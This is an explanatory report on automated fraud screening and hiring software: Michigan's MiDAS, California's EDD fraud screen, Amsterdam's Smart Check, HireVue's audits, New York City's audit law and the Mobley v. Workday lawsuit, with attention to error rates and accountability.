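According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and results released in December 2016 showed that it was wrong in 93% of the cases the state had re-examined. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the exact count as 20,965 of 22,427.

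Michigan Public's headline overstated the problem by applying the 93% to the state's fraud findings in general. The Associated Press (2017) described it as the error rate for cases that the computer had decided. The error rate for the other cases appeared lower, but still high. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that it was working through about 28,000 more cases and had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year. A reversal means only that the state withdrew its fraud finding. Some of these people may have received too much money by honest mistake.

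By August 2017, the agency had reviewed more than 62,000 cases in which people had paid or owed a fraud penalty and had not appealed, and it had reversed about 44,000 of them (WKAR, 2017). A count of successful appeals would have missed all 44,000. People often don't contest a frightening fraud letter from the government, even when they are right. The public databases contain a single entry for all of this, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 373*.

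### Who paid in Michigan

Claimants bore the first consequences. Michigan garnished their wages and kept their tax refunds, and it brought criminal charges against 186 people before dropping them in 2017. The head of the agency lost her post in January 2017 and moved to "special projects". A week later, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a federal judge approved an agreement that stopped collection until an employee had reviewed each case and confirmed the fraud. The state also began refunding $20.8 million.

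The class action *Bauserman v. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency* sought damages for losses that refunds did not cover, such as those from a bankruptcy or a missed rent payment. The state fought the suit for years. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people could sue the state for money over violations of their rights under the state constitution. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that the Court of Claims approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024, more than eight years after the suit began. That is roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees. The class is small compared with the 44,000 reversed cases.

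The refunds were incomplete. In 2021 a woman whom the agency had cleared of fraud told Bridge Michigan that the state had still taken her $614 tax refund in 2017. A lawyer in the same story was getting daily calls about problems like the earlier ones, although staff now had to review every accusation.

The contractors were harder to hold liable. In the federal lawsuit *Cahoo v. SAS*, claimants sued agency officials and the companies for violating their right to due process, roughly the right to notice and a hearing before the government takes your property. In 2019 a federal appeals court allowed the claim against the officials to go ahead, but it did not find anyone liable or settle what the companies owed.

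The Constitution restrains governments, so a claimant suing a private software firm for violating it must persuade the court that the firm was acting for the state. The claimant must then trace a particular false accusation to that firm's part of the work. Several companies contributed to MiDAS, while the agency chose to run it without human review and sent out the notices. A contractor that built what its customer ordered has a reasonable defense to such a claim.

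Ordinary product law didn't help the claimants much either. They had no warranty on MiDAS because they hadn't bought it, and they could hardly argue that a sales pitch they never saw had misled them. If anyone had a case against the contractors for overselling, it was the state, which was busy defending itself in court.

### California stops 1.1 million claims

California faced extensive benefit fraud during the pandemic. CalMatters (2023), a news organization that spent a year investigating the state's pandemic benefits, reports that claims rose by 2,300% in early 2020 and that estimates of the fraud range from around $20 billion to $32 billion. The application for a federal program for the self-employed was easy to falsify, and one successful applicant used the name "Poopy Britches". Meanwhile, real workers with a nickname or a hyphenated surname could be held for manual review. The state's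 Employment Development Department (EDD) was under heavy pressure to act.

The department had tried fraud software before. In late 2014 its investigators began using a product from Pondera Solutions, a local start-up, with a $1.75 million federal grant. Pondera advertised that the product had flagged $118 million in potential fraud within three months. The department dropped it in 2016, and now says that the costs outweighed the benefits and that its existing system was already catching the cases the software flagged. A retired investigator told CalMatters that he got up to 300 alerts a day, and that the product could have been huge but needed more staff to follow them up. When CalMatters asked for documents about the contract, the department said it had none, so any count of how many alerts were correct is lost.

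The information company Thomson Reuters bought Pondera in March 2020, and EDD became a customer again that December. The product goes by several names, including Fraud Detect, FraudCaster and ID Risk Analytics. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, used contracts and a design document for Washington, D.C., to describe how it works in its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024). The software combines a benefits agency's records with a commercial database of addresses, criminal records, social media and much else. Rules then generate alerts, which feed a risk score from 0 to 100.

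In Washington, a food-benefit recipient could set off an alert by travelling 25 miles to a big-box store, or by checking the card balance 12 times in a year. Checking a balance once a month seems more like budgeting than fraud. California set its own filters, and EDD's director told CalMatters that the department had put them "on the high end" of what the technology could do.

EDD ran nearly 10 million claims through the screen. According to TPG Online Daily, the screen marked 3.5 million as potentially fraudulent, about 1.9 million of which the department had already disqualified. EDD suspended payment on 1.4 million and told the people behind 1.1 million of them to prove their identity. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature, reported in *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022) that the department gave those people no warning. Anyone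 who did not verify in time lost their account, and honest claimants went several weeks without money while they got their accounts back.

The first count came quickly. The Pacific Coast Business Times published the department's figures in early 2021.

| What had happened to the 1.1 million | Claims |
|---|---|
| Claimant had verified identity | 409,000 |
| Claimant had never opened the email | 454,000 |
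| Claimant had given up or could not verify | 71,000 |
| Claimant had started but not finished | 10,000 |
| Known or suspected fraud | 67,000 |

The remaining 89,000 or so do not appear in the figures. About 600,000 of the 1.1 million stopped claims eventually turned out to be legitimate. That is only about 6% of the claims EDD had screened but more than half of those it had stopped, which is another example of the base-rate problem.

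Nobody knows how many of the other 500,000 were fraudulent. If all of them were, 45% of the flags were correct; if only the 67,000 known or suspected cases were, 6% were. The true share is probably well inside that range. Criminals using stolen identities had no reason to open the email, but as the Legislative Analyst's Office points out, neither did workers whose benefits had already run out.

CalMatters' *How California mistreated its working families* (2022) covered the office's first report on the episode that February, about 14 months after the freeze. The office blamed EDD, arguing that it could have notified people and given them 30 days to prove their identity before cutting them off. With that change, most of the false flags would have meant only some paperwork for honest claimants.

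### How a stopped claim becomes a caught fraud

The department counted claims under the regular state program as fraud if the worker did not confirm their identity when asked. These claims made up most of the $1.3 billion in suspected fraud it estimated for that program. The Legislative Analyst's Office thought this estimate was probably too high. An alternative estimate, based on a report by the governor's task force, was as low as $100 million.

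In April 2021, Thomson Reuters (2021) announced that its product had "helped to identify and prevent up to $60 Billion in fraudulent claims" in California. The announcement cites EDD's *Fraud by the Numbers*, a fact sheet that estimated how much fraud the department had stopped between March 2020 and 16 January 2021. EDD did not break down the $60 billion by tool, and it had used the Thomson Reuters screen for at most seven weeks of those ten and a half months.

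EDD's *Fraud Deterrence and Detection Activities* (2021) used the fairer term "potential fraud", but Government Technology, a magazine for officials who buy such software, repeated the $60 billion figure as fraudulent claims. By then the department had already announced that 409,000 of the people it had cut off were who they said they were. The press release left that out and promised that the product would get money to people in need "faster than ever before".

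The department eventually published a figure for the tool alone in its *Fraud Tools Assessment*, a report required by state law. EDD credited Thomson Reuters with stopping $6.1 billion of fraud in 2020, about a tenth of the number in the press release. It put the total for that year at $27 billion, excluding claims that ID.me, its identity-checking contractor, had kept people from filing.

Even the $6.1 billion figure is doubtful. It represents 703,378 "fraud claims prevented" in 2020 by a tool that EDD switched on that December. Of the 1.1 million claims, 600,000 were legitimate, so only about 500,000 could have been fraudulent. EDD does not explain where the other 200,000 came from, though they may be among the other suspended claims.

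California's Employment Development Department (EDD) could have published the tool's error rates in the assessment. With the consulting firm Accenture, it described the right method, comparing the tool's flags with the final decision on each claim and putting the right and wrong predictions in a table, but it published no such table. It reported that the software had all eight features on an industry checklist, including street-level mapping, and that it remained "a valuable resource". Some of the vendor's information was proprietary, and the department planned to ask for new contract terms to get access to it. In the 2025 edition of its *Fraud Tools Assessment*, EDD was still looking for "constraints and limitations" in what Thomson Reuters had told it about the algorithms.

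That edition also labels the tool's results differently in two programs. In the unemployment program, EDD lists 5,526 "fraud claims prevented" through the tool in the first nine months of 2024. In the disability program, where staff examine the flagged cases before deciding what to do, it lists 5,149 claims "reviewed". Only the second label is justified, because a flag alone cannot establish that a claim is fraudulent.

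The department's definitions also lowered its count of people turned away. It reported to the legislature that it had denied or disqualified 705,000 claims during the pandemic. The Legislative Analyst's Office found that EDD had disqualified 3.4 million under one procedural rule alone, which it had left out because those people had broken paperwork rules rather than eligibility rules. The official counts therefore showed a great deal of fraud prevented and not many people turned away.

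Pondera's founder and chief executive, Jon Coss, had encouraged high expectations of fraud. EPIC's *Screening and Scoring Spotlight* quotes him as saying that in some states 75% of applications to federal programs were "very likely fraud". He was talking about the pandemic programs, where fraud was rampant. But an agency that believes three-quarters of applicants are cheating will think one claim in nine is a low rate for a tool to flag.

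### The complaint and the company's answer

EPIC complained to the Federal Trade Commission in January 2024, arguing that Thomson Reuters was breaking the law on deceptive business practices and credit reporting by selling fraud predictions that were wrong more often than right. It asked the agency to investigate, obtain an injunction and have the model deleted. One of the complaint's authors told StateScoop, in *Nonprofit behind FTC complaint about automated fraud-detection software*, that EPIC's inquiry took three years, partly because the companies had often written the contracts themselves and included little about how their algorithms worked.

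EPIC's complaint relies heavily on California. EPIC found the product in use in at least 42 states, but the 600,000 legitimate claims it flagged come from a single screen, run in an emergency with stricter filters. EPIC also calculates that 46% of flagged claims were not later found legitimate, and calls this the tool's accuracy rate. That figure is an upper limit on the tool's precision. Its accuracy is unknown because nobody counted the fraudulent claims it missed.

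Its evidence from Iowa is less quantitative but more informative about the product. Iowa's contract with Pondera treated any improper payment as fraud, even though such a payment can be the agency's own mistake. After Andrew Dorliae lost his job at Whirlpool in 2018, the state approved his benefits, then reversed its decision after his former employer objected. FraudCaster flagged him for fraud, and the state threatened him with debt collection. He appealed every decision until the state agreed that he had been eligible all along.

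StateScoop's *Automated public-benefit fraud detection used by states subject of new FTC complaint* includes no reply from Thomson Reuters, but the company's sales pages contain what amounts to one. On one page, the company says that its services are there to "support—not replace" agencies' decisions, and that agencies should not deny benefits based on public records alone. Thomson Reuters' *Fraud detection software*, the page for Fraud Detect, has a stricter disclaimer that bars customers from using the data as a factor in deciding whether someone is eligible for government benefits. The same page advertises that one of the company's models identified $130 million in duplicate payments.

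This defence has some merit. EDD chose the filters and decided to stop paying people before asking them anything. A wrong flag does little harm if it only sends a file to an investigator, and the company can fairly say that it sold flags.

In its press release, Thomson Reuters took credit for preventing fraud in California, where the department did the preventing by stopping payments. If the company shares the credit when a stopped claim turns out to be fraudulent, it is hard to see why it bears no responsibility when the claim turns out to be honest. The disclaimer is also odd for a product the company markets to benefits agencies for vetting applicants. As in Michigan, claimants bore the consequences of the errors, and California kept the tool.

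### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to develop its model properly. From 2021, its welfare department worked on Smart Check, which was meant to pick out applications for social assistance that needed a closer look. The City of Amsterdam wrote in the Dutch government's public algorithm register that the model used 15 data points and was trained on past cases. A citizens' council on work and income advised on its design and use, according to Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024).

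Amsterdam tested the model for bias, found some, and revised it. The city then said in the register that the model was better than staff at judging which applications deserved investigation, and that it treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic, such as age and nationality. The city added that it would use the pilot to decide whether the new way of working was better for residents.

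Amsterdam scrapped Smart Check after running it on live applications and finding that it was still neither fair nor effective, MIT Technology Review (2025) reported in an investigation with Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. Some biases remained, including one against women, according to a project summary hosted by the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

So Amsterdam had also overclaimed, even without a vendor's sales pitch. Its claims probably rested on honest tests, but doing well on past cases did not guarantee that the model would do well on new applicants. Unlike Michigan and California, the city had said in advance what results would change its mind, and then checked for them.

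### Seller, pilot or openness

| | Michigan | California | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a first error count | Three years | Weeks for a partial count, about 14 months for a published finding that most flags were wrong | None for the public at large, since the city found the problem in the pilot |
| Who did the counting | The agency, under pressure from Congress | The department, then the legislature's advisers | The city, then reporters |
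| What outsiders could study | Totals of reversed cases, and court files | Totals of stopped and verified claims | Several versions of the model, and data on how it had judged real applicants |

California could quickly count the claims its screen had wrongly flagged because EDD required 1.1 million people to prove their identity. This accidentally tested the screen, though the work of providing evidence fell on the claimants. Michigan also questioned its claimants, but it treated those who didn't reply as guilty, so it didn't learn about its errors until it reviewed the files.

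Amsterdam's record is the most complete. This may be because the city had no vendor with trade secrets to protect, ran a pilot, and released the model and data in response to a public records request.

Having no vendor made it easier for Amsterdam to be open about its system. California's EDD had to consider renegotiating a contract to find out how its own fraud screen worked. But governments can also be secretive without a vendor, as Idaho was about its Medicaid formula.

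Amsterdam's pilot matters more than its disclosures, because without the pilot the city would have had nothing to disclose except the hopeful entry in its register. A pilot's value also depends on what it measures. California's trial of Pondera ran for well over a year between 2014 and 2016 and produced a dollar figure for flags, but no documents from it survive, and accounts differ on why it ended. Amsterdam measured whether the flags were right and whom they affected.

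MIT Technology Review and its partners could examine how the model had treated real applicants because Amsterdam gave them the means. Had the city refused, the public would have known only that a pilot took place and that the city had lost interest. One city isn't enough to separate the three causes cleanly, but the comparison with California suggests that the pilot and the openness mattered most, and that a vendor keeps failures from being noticed mainly by making both harder to arrange.

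Amsterdam's failure was also easier to admit, because the city had only stopped a trial, while Michigan had made tens of thousands of false accusations and faced a large bill. When a city catches its own mistake early, incident databases have very little to record. Other cities may have quietly dropped similar models after a disappointing trial, and their results would be as useful to the next buyer as Amsterdam's, if anyone could find them.

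## Audits of hiring software at HireVue and under New York City law

Amsterdam tested its fraud model to decide whether to use it. HireVue, a Utah company that sells software for video job interviews, already had hundreds of customers and a complaint against it at the FTC when it commissioned an audit. It published the report and quoted the most favorable sentence in a press release. New York City has since made audits compulsory for many employers that hire with such software. The HireVue and New York cases show how much buyers and applicants can learn from voluntary and compulsory audits.

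### What HireVue scored

HireVue candidates answer a fixed list of timed questions on webcam. Some employers watch the recordings themselves, while others have software rate them. The software considered candidates' words, tone of voice and facial movements, though HireVue began phasing out the use of facial movements in 2020. HireVue built some custom scoring models based on an outcome the employer cared about, such as sales, length of service or performance reviews. It also sold ready-made assessments of eight general qualities, including adaptability and willingness to learn.

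HireVue said its software could reveal a candidate's "cognitive ability", "psychological traits", "emotional intelligence" and "social aptitudes" from tens of thousands of data points per interview, according to *In re HireVue*, a summary by the privacy group EPIC of its case against the company. HireVue also marketed the software as a way to take bias out of hiring. The Washington Post's *Rights group files federal complaint against AI-hiring firm HireVue* (2019) reported that more than 100 employers had used the assessments on over a million candidates, who never learned their scores.

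Facial analysis was the part of HireVue's assessment with the weakest scientific support. The neuroscientist Lisa Feldman Barrett had led a review of more than 1,000 papers on whether faces show emotion in a universal way and how well algorithms can read them. In The Washington Post's *A face-scanning algorithm increasingly decides whether you deserve the job*, she was "strongly skeptical" that the system could understand what it was looking at. She later said in Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) that a smile shows almost nothing about a person.

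HireVue's own research came close to supporting her view. According to Lindsey Zuloaga, the company's chief data scientist, nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact (Kahn, 2021, *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*). Yet according to EPIC, HireVue had earlier said that facial expressions determined 10% to 30% of a candidate's score.

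Both figures could be right. Zuloaga explained in *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, an article from the human resources trade association SHRM, that people's words and facial expressions often match, so the face mostly repeats information the model already has. But then facial analysis would matter most for candidates whose expressions and words don't match. Some of them would be people with disabilities or from cultures with different habits of expression, and the employer would be misjudging them for almost no gain in accuracy.

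Zuloaga's percentages are shares of a model's predictive power, so they don't measure how well the words predicted anything. Merve Hickok, a lecturer on AI ethics and former HR executive, objected in the SHRM article that software could not follow the nuances of an answer. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution told Wired that using AI to judge someone's ability from video, audio or text was far-fetched. Hickok's objection is weaker now because language software has improved enormously since 2021. Engler's has held up better, because an interview could be a poor guide to how someone does the job even if software understood every word of it.

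Kevin Parker, then HireVue's chief executive, defended the software as consistent. He told SHRM that no company could interview 1,000 people by hand in the same way, and that algorithms could at least judge all of them alike. Zuloaga said that software that judged people merely by watching how they talk would be "a horrible model", and that HireVue did not work that way. Parker also told Kahn that only about 20% of customers used the scoring. EPIC had told the FTC that 700 companies relied on the assessments, but by Parker's figure the number was probably nearer 140.

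### EPIC's complaint and the end of facial analysis

EPIC filed a complaint about HireVue with the FTC in November 2019, a month after The Washington Post published an investigation of the company. EPIC's narrow deception charge concerned HireVue's statement that it did not use facial recognition. HireVue meant that it did not identify people by their faces, but the FTC's definition also covers software that reads expressions from the geometry of a face, so EPIC called the statement false.

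The complaint also raised the bigger question of whether the scores worked. EPIC alleged that HireVue had not ensured the accuracy, reliability or validity of its assessments, but listed this as a breach of the Universal Guidelines for AI, principles that many experts have endorsed but no regulator enforces. The allegation would also have been hard to prove. ProPublica could test COMPAS because public offices gave it both the scores and the later arrests. Testing HireVue the same way would require the scores and the job performance of the people hired, which reporters can't get from a private employer through a public records request.

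EPIC's page on the case lists no decision by the FTC. The complaint seems to have worked through publicity instead. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had dropped facial analysis, saying that advances in language processing had made it nearly redundant. Parker told Wired that the feature was "adding some value for customers, but it wasn't worth the concern". EPIC's lawyer John Davisson was surprised, because he had considered facial analysis a keystone of the product.

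HireVue had stopped building facial features into new models ten months earlier, in March 2020, but it removed them from existing models only as each came up for annual review. Some candidates may therefore have received scores based partly on their faces long after the company had concluded that facial analysis added little. HireVue kept analyzing tone of voice and pauses, which Zuloaga described as small factors under review for bias.

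The public record of this is an AI Incident Database entry, *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants*, which describes the removal of the feature. It's hard to see what else the database could have described. Any mistakes would have harmed candidates, but none of them could tell whether a facial expression had lost them a job, so they didn't have enough information to complain.

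### What the auditor checked

HireVue hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), the firm of Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a well-known book about algorithmic decisions. HireVue's announcement of the results, *Industry leadership* (Zuloaga, 2021), misstated the book's title as *Algorithms of Math Destruction*. ORCAA did the audit in April and May 2020. The two companies chose to examine one use of the software, the ready-made assessments for campus and early-career hiring. The top-ranked candidates went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest.

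ORCAA then asked people with a stake in the software how it could fail. They included HireVue's teams, a client, and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. ORCAA sorted their concerns by importance and agreed with HireVue on a list of fixes.

ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". To assess accuracy, ORCAA checked whether the software's scores matched those that trained human raters would have given or that candidates would have achieved in psychometric tests. Software could pass this check and still fail to predict who will do the job well, if the raters or tests can't predict it either.

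ORCAA acknowledged that the audit was not comprehensive, that it did not cover custom assessments, and that ORCAA had relied on HireVue's word about whether the fixes were in place. One of those fixes concerned the roughly 5% of videos that HireVue's software set aside for a human reviewer because they contained too little usable speech. The share set aside differed between ethnic groups, mainly because minority candidates more often gave very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue let the software score these answers, which closed the gap in referrals. ORCAA's report does not cover whether the candidates did better or worse with the software than they would have with a human reviewer.

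### What HireVue made of the audit

In its press release, HireVue (2021) called the audited assessment "a representative use case", but ORCAA had written that it was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall". The company did quote ORCAA's conclusion with the qualification about fairness and bias. It also released the whole report, although VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* noted that readers had to sign a legal agreement to read its eight pages. Wired reported the company as making a stronger claim, that the audit showed its software does not harbor bias.

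Others in the auditing field objected. Liz O'Sullivan, who co-founded a company that monitors algorithms, said in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that turning a thoughtful analysis into "marketing collateral" undermined the whole field. Ryan Carrier, whose organization certifies auditors, said in HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) that reports like HireVue's were "a consulting gig" and not audits.

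HireVue told The Markup that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use case, and that the one they chose overlapped substantially with what most candidates go through. ORCAA did not examine the code or the training data, but Zuloaga said the company had not limited its access. In HireVue's favor, ORCAA noted in its report that most companies in HireVue's position commissioned no audit at all. ORCAA had also asked for a challenging use case, and a hard case that passes is some evidence about easier ones. It is much weaker evidence about thousands of custom models, each fitted to one job at one company.

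O'Neil told The Markup that she most often loses work because lawyers fear an audit will find a problem the company can't fix, after which it can no longer plead ignorance. Companies that expect bad news therefore tend not to hire an auditor, so published audits will give too favorable a picture of the products on the market.

In April 2021 HireVue (2021) publicized a review by Landers Workforce Science, which found that the psychology behind its assessments "reaches or exceeds industry standards". That finding compares HireVue's methods with those of other test makers, so it is reassuring only to the extent that the industry's methods are sound. In January 2023 HireVue advertised its latest audit as a "proactive step" before there were any results. The audit followed the rules New York City had proposed for its new hiring law, which would soon require HireVue's customers there to have such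 an audit.

### A deaf employee's interview at Intuit

According to ORCAA's report, HireVue had compared native English speakers with non-native ones but was still working with a transcription company to find out how accents affected scores. HireVue could rarely check for bias against disabled people, because employers seldom collect disability information from applicants.

In March 2025 the ACLU, a civil liberties group, filed *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) about D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who had worked in tax support at the software company Intuit since 2019 and had earned bonuses every year. In 2024, encouraged by her manager, she applied for a promotion that required a HireVue interview. She asked for a human captioner, and Intuit told her that the software had subtitles she could turn on. According to the complaint, it didn't, so she relied on her browser's automatic captions,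 which made more mistakes. Intuit rejected her and later sent feedback advising her to give more concise answers and to "practice active listening".

The ACLU cites a study in which speech recognition got half the words wrong on average for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. A score based on such a transcript would be worthless, but the complaint includes no transcript or score. The ACLU infers from the sender's address and the generic wording that HireVue's software wrote the feedback. It also describes what the scoring can do but doesn't establish that Intuit had turned it on. If Intuit only watched the recordings, as some customers did, most of the argument about speech recognition would no longer apply, though the argument about captions still would.

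An earlier episode in the complaint is better evidence of a software failure. Intuit used another program to check how closely its staff followed scripts on customer calls, and it gave D.K. low marks. She and her manager worked out that it was recognizing her speech incorrectly. To fix this, Intuit moved her from phone calls to text chat. D.K. and her manager could catch the error because she knew what she had said and the manager knew the script, but she had no similar way to check the software after the HireVue interview.

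HR Dive reported that the ACLU filed the complaint with Colorado's civil rights agency and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles job discrimination. No ruling appears to be public as of early December 2026.

### New York's law and the impact ratio

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city must do three things:

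- hire an independent auditor every year to test the tool for bias by sex and by race or ethnicity
- publish a summary of the results on its website
- tell applicants that it uses the tool

Fines under the New York City law run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law places duties on employers but not on vendors such as HireVue or Workday, though the vendors hold most of the data an auditor would want.

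The auditor's main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. ORCAA's report has a simple example, in which 75% of men and 70% of women pass a test:

impact ratio = 0.70 ÷ 0.75 = 0.93

For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection method may be discriminatory. In the example, the ratio would fall below 0.8 if the women's pass rate were under 60%. A low ratio does not prove discrimination, since the employer can argue that the test measures something the job requires. Local Law 144 itself sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool.

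A tool can get a perfect impact ratio and still be useless. If the software rejected applicants by tossing a coin, half the men and half the women would pass, for a ratio of 1.0, and the employer would turn away half of the people who would have been good at the job. The auditor would find nothing wrong, because the law requires only a comparison of how the tool treats different groups. The four-fifths rule makes this worse, because people tend to question whether a test is relevant to the job after it produces a bad ratio. A tool that picks people at random across all groups may never be checked for relevance.

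Voluntary audits already had this problem. Pymetrics, which assesses applicants with simple games, let auditors examine its code, and they found it largely free of social bias. *Who audits the auditors* points out that the auditors did not address whether the games picked out the best applicants. An employer shown a clean bias audit could easily take it as evidence that the product works.

The law's audits also don't measure what happened in D.K.'s case. They don't cover disability, and they may leave out any racial group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The exemption has a statistical rationale, since ratios for very small groups are unstable, but it mostly removes Indigenous applicants.

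### Why a missing report proves nothing

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes how 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for the published audits in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each site, as a determined applicant might. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city.

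The lack of posted audit reports doesn't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. "Null Compliance" takes its title from this problem. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a human decision, and the employer judges whether that is so. Two companies can therefore use identical software when only one of them needs an audit. An employer for which students found no report may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool isn't covered, may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have sent its notices by email, posted its report where students couldn't find it, or withheld a bad result.

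The researchers surveyed the employers directly, but only 26 completed the survey, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One of the others said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, which is a kind of success for the law but gives no information about the tools. The sample leaned towards companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it shows little about warehouses or shops. The students did not submit applications, so they could not have seen notices that arrive afterwards.

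Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that in their experience many, if not most, tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. Several of them had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The Cornell team also knew of one employer whose report showed ratios below 0.8 in two areas and had disappeared from its website.

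Financial incentives are enough to explain why employers would withhold bad audit results. Breaking Local Law 144 costs at most $547,500 a year for one violation, and only if the regulator notices. A published impact ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a federal discrimination case, which might cost far more. Outsiders can't distinguish an employer that withholds its results from one that doesn't use a hiring tool.

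### The comptroller checks the city

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints to enforce the law. The state comptroller audited its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and reported in December 2025 that it was "ineffective". According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The department did not use its own workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though both were available to it.

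The choice of companies was a problem because the 32 came from lists that Cornell and the ACLU had compiled of employers with published audits. The department was therefore inspecting companies that had made some effort to comply, and it still missed most of what the comptroller found. It had no list of companies that had not published audits.

When the state comptroller's staff called 311, the city's public helpline, to report problems with hiring software, operators misrouted 75% of the calls, which never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer. Even if operators routed every call correctly, the department would receive few complaints, because an applicant would need to know that an employer had used a tool, that the law covered it, and that the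 audit was missing or defective.

The department told the comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had kept it to responding to complaints. Because it had looked so little, the lack of evidence is not very informative. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training, proper tracking of cases, closer reviews of bias audits with help from the technology office, and demonstrations of the tools.

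The city declined to research why so few people complain, to set up a way to find violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had referred to it. Timko and Schmidt expect firmer enforcement, but they work for DCI, a consultancy that sells audits under this law and that HireVue hired for its own audit, so they have a reason to want employers worried. The city's promises date from the end of 2025, and nothing published since appears to show which ones it has kept.

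## The Workday lawsuit over automated job screening

New York's audit law puts duties on employers but not on the vendors whose software they use. In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued a vendor, Workday, and none of the employers that had turned him down. Workday is a California company whose software handles job applications for thousands of employers. *Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a software company can be liable for discrimination in the way its product sorts applicants. So far, judges have ruled on whom applicants can sue, who can join the case and what evidence Workday must hand over. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

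### A hundred rejections

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. The Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) recounts his claim that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday and been rejected every time. He says one job, at Hewlett Packard, had the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing there. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected by 1:50 a.m.

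Mobley could connect these rejections because Workday's name appeared in the addresses he used to apply and on some of the tests he took. To an applicant who saw only the employers' names, a hundred rejections would have seemed unrelated. Even so, his case was slow to reach a court. According to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025), he complained to the EEOC in June 2021, and the agency dismissed his complaint in November 2022.

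Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of his lawsuit in January 2024 but let him try again. She thought one man's experience was not enough to show a broad disparity (Law and the Workplace, *Judge Grants Workday Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action*, 2024). His second version gave more detail about the jobs and quoted Workday's website.

It is hard to say how much a hundred rejections prove. According to figures from the plaintiffs in Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance of success, an applicant would fail 100 times in a row about once in 2,700 tries:

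(1 − 27/356)^100 ≈ 0.0004

Applicants' chances differ, and those who find work stop applying, so people who have sent 100 applications probably have worse odds than average. Someone with a 2% chance of success on each application would have a 13% chance of being rejected 100 times in a row. The rejections are poor evidence of what the software did, though they are a good reason to look at the data. In July 2024, Lin only had to decide whether discrimination was a plausible explanation, and she ruled that it was.

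### When a vendor counts as an employer's agent

Workday argued that laws against job discrimination bind employers and employment agencies, and that a software vendor is neither. Lin agreed that it was not an employment agency, because it did not find candidates for employers. She let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, which has five steps:

1. The federal laws on race, age and disability discrimination define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer.
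2. Several federal appeals courts have held that an outside company is liable in its own right if an employer hands it a job that employers traditionally do.
3. Rejecting applicants and choosing whom to interview are such jobs.
4. Mobley alleges that Workday's customers handed these jobs to its software, which recommends some people and rejects others.
5. If that is true, Workday counts as an employer under these laws and can be liable for the results.

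Most of the factual dispute is about the fourth step. Lin illustrated the limit with an employer that sorts its applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and deletes everyone over 40. The company that made the spreadsheet is not the employer's agent, because its program took no part in choosing. An email provider is not an agent either if the employer uses its service to send the rejections. Mobley claims that Workday's software does more than apply rules the employer has set.

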